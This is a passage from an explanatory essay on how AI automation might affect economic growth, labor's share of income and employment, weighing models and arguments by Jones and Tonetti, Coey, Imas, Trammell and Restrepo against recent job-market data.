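The finding holds up better in some industries. With the rate halved, machines still lead by at least 2.0 points a year in computers and 2.2 in retail, though the lower bound for software is negative. The finding also holds when σ is changed to 0.1, with the lead in private business still 2.2 points.

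The forecasts depend on the same estimates. With the other inputs unchanged, halving x in the formula for Φ gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3 percent a year. So an error of this size in ChatGPT's historical estimates could change the forecast from a slow acceleration to a slowdown. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine ChatGPT's instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty.

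### Can firms work around weak links?

In the model, the list of tasks and σ are fixed, and new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding production back. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow with investment, and points out that AI could make people more productive at the remaining human tasks.

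Substitutes can also appear where none existed. In an earlier essay, *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) revisits Baumol's example of live music. Recordings gave listeners a good alternative to the concert hall, as Baumol acknowledged.

Jones and Tonetti have a partial reply. Their list of tasks stays fixed, but the method for each task can change. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which new products need new tasks, and report that many of the predictions were the same. This answers the complaint about new methods better than the one about directed research. If a shortage of nurses or electricians made their work very expensive, the reward for automating it would grow, and past averages might understate how quickly machines would take it over. Coey offers no alternative forecast, and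 concedes that building such a model is much harder than suggesting one.

### Will AI reach the last tasks sooner?

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another. It also expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. Human labor would then no longer limit growth, so σ would no longer matter, and the remaining limits would mostly be things like energy. The claim about σ goes too far, because if energy became the scarce input, the elasticity between energy and everything else would limit growth in the same way.

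Jones bases his case for delay on history. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived, and new technologies have often spread slowly. He notes in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop, counting from a well-known 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

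AI's recent progress on cognitive work has been much faster than past automation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting. The share of projects on which the best agent fell short of a professional dropped from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a decline of about 40 percent in 13 months. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines took over less than 2 percent of the remaining human tasks in a typical year.

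The index measures what agents can do on a sample of projects, while the historical rate estimates how much work businesses had automated. The index leaves out physical work, in-person care, the continuing responsibilities of an ordinary job, and what a company would spend on checking the work and redoing failures. Even a perfect score would correspond only to the cognitive row of the table, although AI that could also do research might speed up the automation of physical work.

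Better AI test scores may not settle the argument about growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because of disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

### Low growth and living standards

A low growth rate can follow a very large improvement in living standards. Coey's 2025 essay describes an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where productivity rises without limit in code but never in houses. As in Baumol's model, growth fades toward zero, but people still have all the code the economy produces. Coey concludes that economists should ask which sectors AI will transform and how much those sectors matter to people.

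The size of the improvement still depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose half of all spending initially goes to code, and the people who write it can move freely into building houses. Living standards can then at most double if houses and code are perfect complements, quadruple if the elasticity is 0.5, and rise tenfold if it is 0.7. These gains would normally raise measured GDP as they happened, and growth would fade only afterward.

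Coey accepts this if rich and poor people divide their spending in the same way, but in practice they do not. GDP can also miss new products and better quality. In Nordhaus's well-known example of lighting, people gained far more from cheap light than GDP recorded. Medical research might produce a larger gap of this kind. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than its effect on growth.

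## Where would people still work if machines could also do service jobs?

Workers who left farms and factories moved into services that machines could not perform. AI can also do service work, so the sector that took in those workers may now be losing jobs itself. A bookkeeper replaced by software may find that software also does much of the work in insurance, travel and customer support.

People could keep service jobs that machines can't do, or can do only at great cost. They could also keep jobs where buyers want a person, as at a concert. That preference could outlast the technical limits, which may disappear as machines improve. We can hardly tell the two reasons apart in the historical record, because buyers of most services never had the option of choosing a machine.

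### The case for a relational sector

The economist Alex Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks the preference for people is strong enough to support a large part of the economy. In the 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and handmade goods.

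The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes everything that machines can produce, which Imas calls commodities, much cheaper.
2. Lower prices raise real incomes, because the same money buys more.
3. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on relational goods.
4. Jobs follow the spending, because a machine cannot supply the human part.

Cost disease would then help workers. Relational services would become more expensive relative to commodities and, if people kept buying them, would take a larger share of spending.

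The third step is the least certain. Imas supports it by arguing that people want some things partly because others can't have them, and that this desire is harder to satisfy than hunger. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, and an AI-generated print gained 21 percent. These percentages measure the value of exclusivity, not how much more buyers paid for human work.

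Imas described the result differently in a 2026 interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, saying that the number of copies did not affect the value of the AI print. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human work than to AI work, but the size of the gap is unclear. The result also may not carry over to nursing or teaching, because rarity is much of the appeal of an art print, whereas most patients want a nurse who is available.

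### Do richer people want services or people?

Imas also cites American household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Comin and colleagues likewise estimate that the income elasticity of services is above one.

Even if demand for services rises quickly with income, demand for human involvement may not. Restaurant customers pay for food, a pleasant room and an evening without cooking, as well as for the waiter's service and company. If families eat out more as they get richer, they may want any of these things, and machines could eventually provide all of them except the waiter's company.

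Another problem for the argument is that machine services can replace human ones. Goods and services are complements overall, but a lesson from a machine serves the same purpose as a lesson from a person. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of lesson is above one, cheaper machine lessons will draw spending away from human teachers. Similarly, the large household staffs in Baumol's examples nearly vanished as wages rose, even though the country was getting richer.

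Economists could test this by measuring what buyers would pay for the same service with and without a person. Imas proposed such a study in the interview with Patel and said the data do not exist yet.

According to Imas, the more relational categories of spending already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers. The figure covers whole industries, and many of the jobs in them exist because no machine can yet do them. Imas expects the human part of such jobs to become more important as machines take over the rest. A doctor might spend less time on insurance forms and more time explaining a diagnosis. But with less paperwork, each doctor could also see more patients, so the number of doctors would fall unless patients wanted more or longer visits.

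### Jobs that outlasted their machines

Machines can already do much of the work in a few occupations that still employ people. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, by Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, begins with the player piano, invented in 1895. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and the United States has over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters, only slightly below the peak. It also has 3.2 million cashiers despite self-checkout, and 67,500 travel agents despite online booking.

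Musicians are the clearest case, because recordings are nearly free and often better than the band in the bar. But one reader of the essay pointed out that the population has grown more than 4.5-fold since 1900 and the number of musicians only 2.5-fold, so musicians are now a little over half as common as they were. Waiters are weaker evidence, because a tablet can't carry plates. Ozimek's observation about expensive restaurants is more telling. They are less likely to use tablets and may employ more staff per table, so customers who can afford to choose seem to want the service.

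Ozimek does not claim that a preference for people always protects jobs. Cinemas laid off their musicians when films gained sound, and factories make most furniture, although craft fairs survive.

### How a mild preference for people could dominate spending

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, studies a narrower category, the human-intrinsic good, which by definition requires a human provider. A concert by human performers is one. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from March 2026, first shows how such goods could come to dominate the economy. Suppose people's satisfaction u depends on the quantity K of machine-made goods and the quantity L of human-provided ones:

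u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-provided goods at most 1, so the preference for people is mild. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human-provided ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives labor's share of spending:

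labor's share = L e^(−L) / (L e^(−L) + 10K e^(−K))

L stays at 1 because the number of people doesn't grow as machines multiply. Labor's share rises from about 9 percent at K = 1 to 52 percent at K = 5 and 99 percent at K = 10. Once machine-made goods are plentiful, doubling their quantity cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls.

### Why the share could fall anyway

Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share of income to approach zero in the long run. The main reason is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. To represent this, Trammell replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number N that rises as new goods appear:

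u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With K and N both at 10 and L still at 1, labor's share is 9 percent. If K rises to 100 but nobody invents new goods, so N stays at 10, labor's share rises to 99 percent. If N also rises to 100, labor's share falls to 1 percent. The forecast therefore depends on whether new machine-made goods appear as fast as the old ones become plentiful.

Trammell gives the example of an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly everything else on singers. Instead, people bought cars and smartphones, and spending on singers remained tiny. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector now makes up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent of GDP.

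Human work would also compete for spending with other scarce things. Land, minerals and patented products may stay in limited supply. Armies and litigants may keep buying more machine-made services to outdo their opponents. Some rich people may always want more capital, for instance to fund research or to own more than their rivals.

Time is limited as well. Let L now be the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided goods, with the rest going to machine-made ones of quality N:

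u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

When N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds one, spending any time on the human-provided good lowers satisfaction, even if the good is free. Trammell thinks that, for this reason, rich people who prefer driverless taxis would refuse a free ride with a human driver. The argument is weaker for performances, since an audience can enjoy the result of years of practice in one evening. Trammell also concedes that people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play better.

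### What today's rich can and cannot tell us

Imas points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and original art even though they could afford any machine-made product. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objected that rich people have bought more human work than poor people have since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. A medieval lord's budget would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends money today, because most of what that American buys did not exist then.

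In the interview with Patel, Imas answered that performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector includes doctors, teachers and many others whose jobs are only partly relational. This broader definition makes the sector much larger, but it also includes more work that people do only because machines can't. The choices of today's rich tell us more than those of medieval lords, because today's rich can already choose among a vast range of factory goods. But their choices can't show whether they would prefer a human teacher to a machine that nobody has invented.

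Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) contains evidence for both sides. Using American data on 362 categories of goods and services, Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on products that take a lot of labor to make. That should raise labor's share of income as the country grows richer, but the labor share fell because technology made production more capital-intensive. Trammell attributes this largely to new products and new uses for capital. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall and argues only that relational work can remain a substantial part of the economy. The size of the past fall is also disputed. Imas told Patel that one study that holds accounting methods constant finds no fall.

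### Jobs, wages and the labor share

People can keep their jobs and earn higher wages even as labor's share of income falls sharply. If total income rose a hundredfold while total wages only doubled, a labor share of 60 percent would fall to 1.2 percent.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do any kind of work given enough computing power. Some work, such as energy production or science, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth cannot continue indefinitely without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

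A worker's wage then cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is output per unit of computing power. Wages add up to AH, so labor's share is H/(Q + H). It is one half when Q equals H and 1 percent when Q is 99 times H. Total wages stay the same as Q grows, while the owners of computing power receive all the additional income.

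Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if they need land or energy that the AI economy has made expensive. Even if total wages don't fall, people whose rare skills machines suddenly acquire could lose a great deal.

The cap on wages depends on the assumption that enough computing power can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best possible treatment because it lacked a human touch. Most would not, but they want a healthy child, whereas a concert audience is paying partly for the performer. By Trammell's definition, no amount of computing power can supply a human-intrinsic good. Technical limits could also weaken the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends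 the model to make physical tasks harder to automate than cognitive ones, and finds that labor can then keep a positive share of income.

### Who would pay for relational work?

Imas's second step, in which lower prices make people richer, helps only those who still have an income. Suppose that people earn wages only by providing human services. Workers spend half of their income on such services, and capital owners spend a tenth of theirs. Labor's share s must then satisfy

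s = 0.5s + 0.1(1 − s)

which gives about 17 percent. If capital income were so widely shared that everyone spent half of their income on human services, labor's share would be 50 percent. Demand for relational work therefore depends on who owns the machines as well as on what people like.

The very rich may spend even less than a tenth, because they invest most of their wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Investment creates work for people today, but it may create little once robots build data centers and other robots. Trammell argued that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth. Imas expected capital owners to consume more if returns fell.

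Ozimek thinks an economy made rich by AI could afford redistribution, and calls redistribution a political problem. To keep people in work, Ozimek would add a wage subsidy, which raises low pay and makes hiring cheaper. Governments could also buy relational work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents, has proposed using revenue from AI's productivity gains to fund jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

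Poorer countries have less to redistribute. Imas says the argument for a relational sector fits rich countries best, because many developing economies grew by making commodities for rich ones. If rich countries automate that production at home, the exporting countries lose the income that would have paid for teachers, nurses and restaurants. Cheap, openly available AI models might instead let poorer countries skip stages of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell advised such countries to prioritize buying shares in companies that will profit from AI, though many have little to invest.

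### The missing white-collar jobs

AI would probably reduce service employment first in office work. A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its 2005–2019 trend had continued. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

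The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million jobs that the trend implies. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

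Farming also shrank partly because fewer young people entered it, so a decline in hiring could be an early stage of a similar shift. But the size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The timing also suggests other causes, since the decline began only months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few firms could have reorganized around AI. The entry-level figures are more direct evidence of AI's effect because they separate industries by how much they use it, although the industries that use AI most may also have hired the most during the pandemic.

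AI may be affecting pay before it affects the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wages grew more slowly after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily, but the study detected no effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among service workers and the lowest paid.

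The 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere are not evidence that the relational sector is growing either, because the total covers all work outside white-collar jobs, including warehouses and building sites as well as nursing homes. It also doesn't show whether people who missed out on office jobs took any of these jobs.
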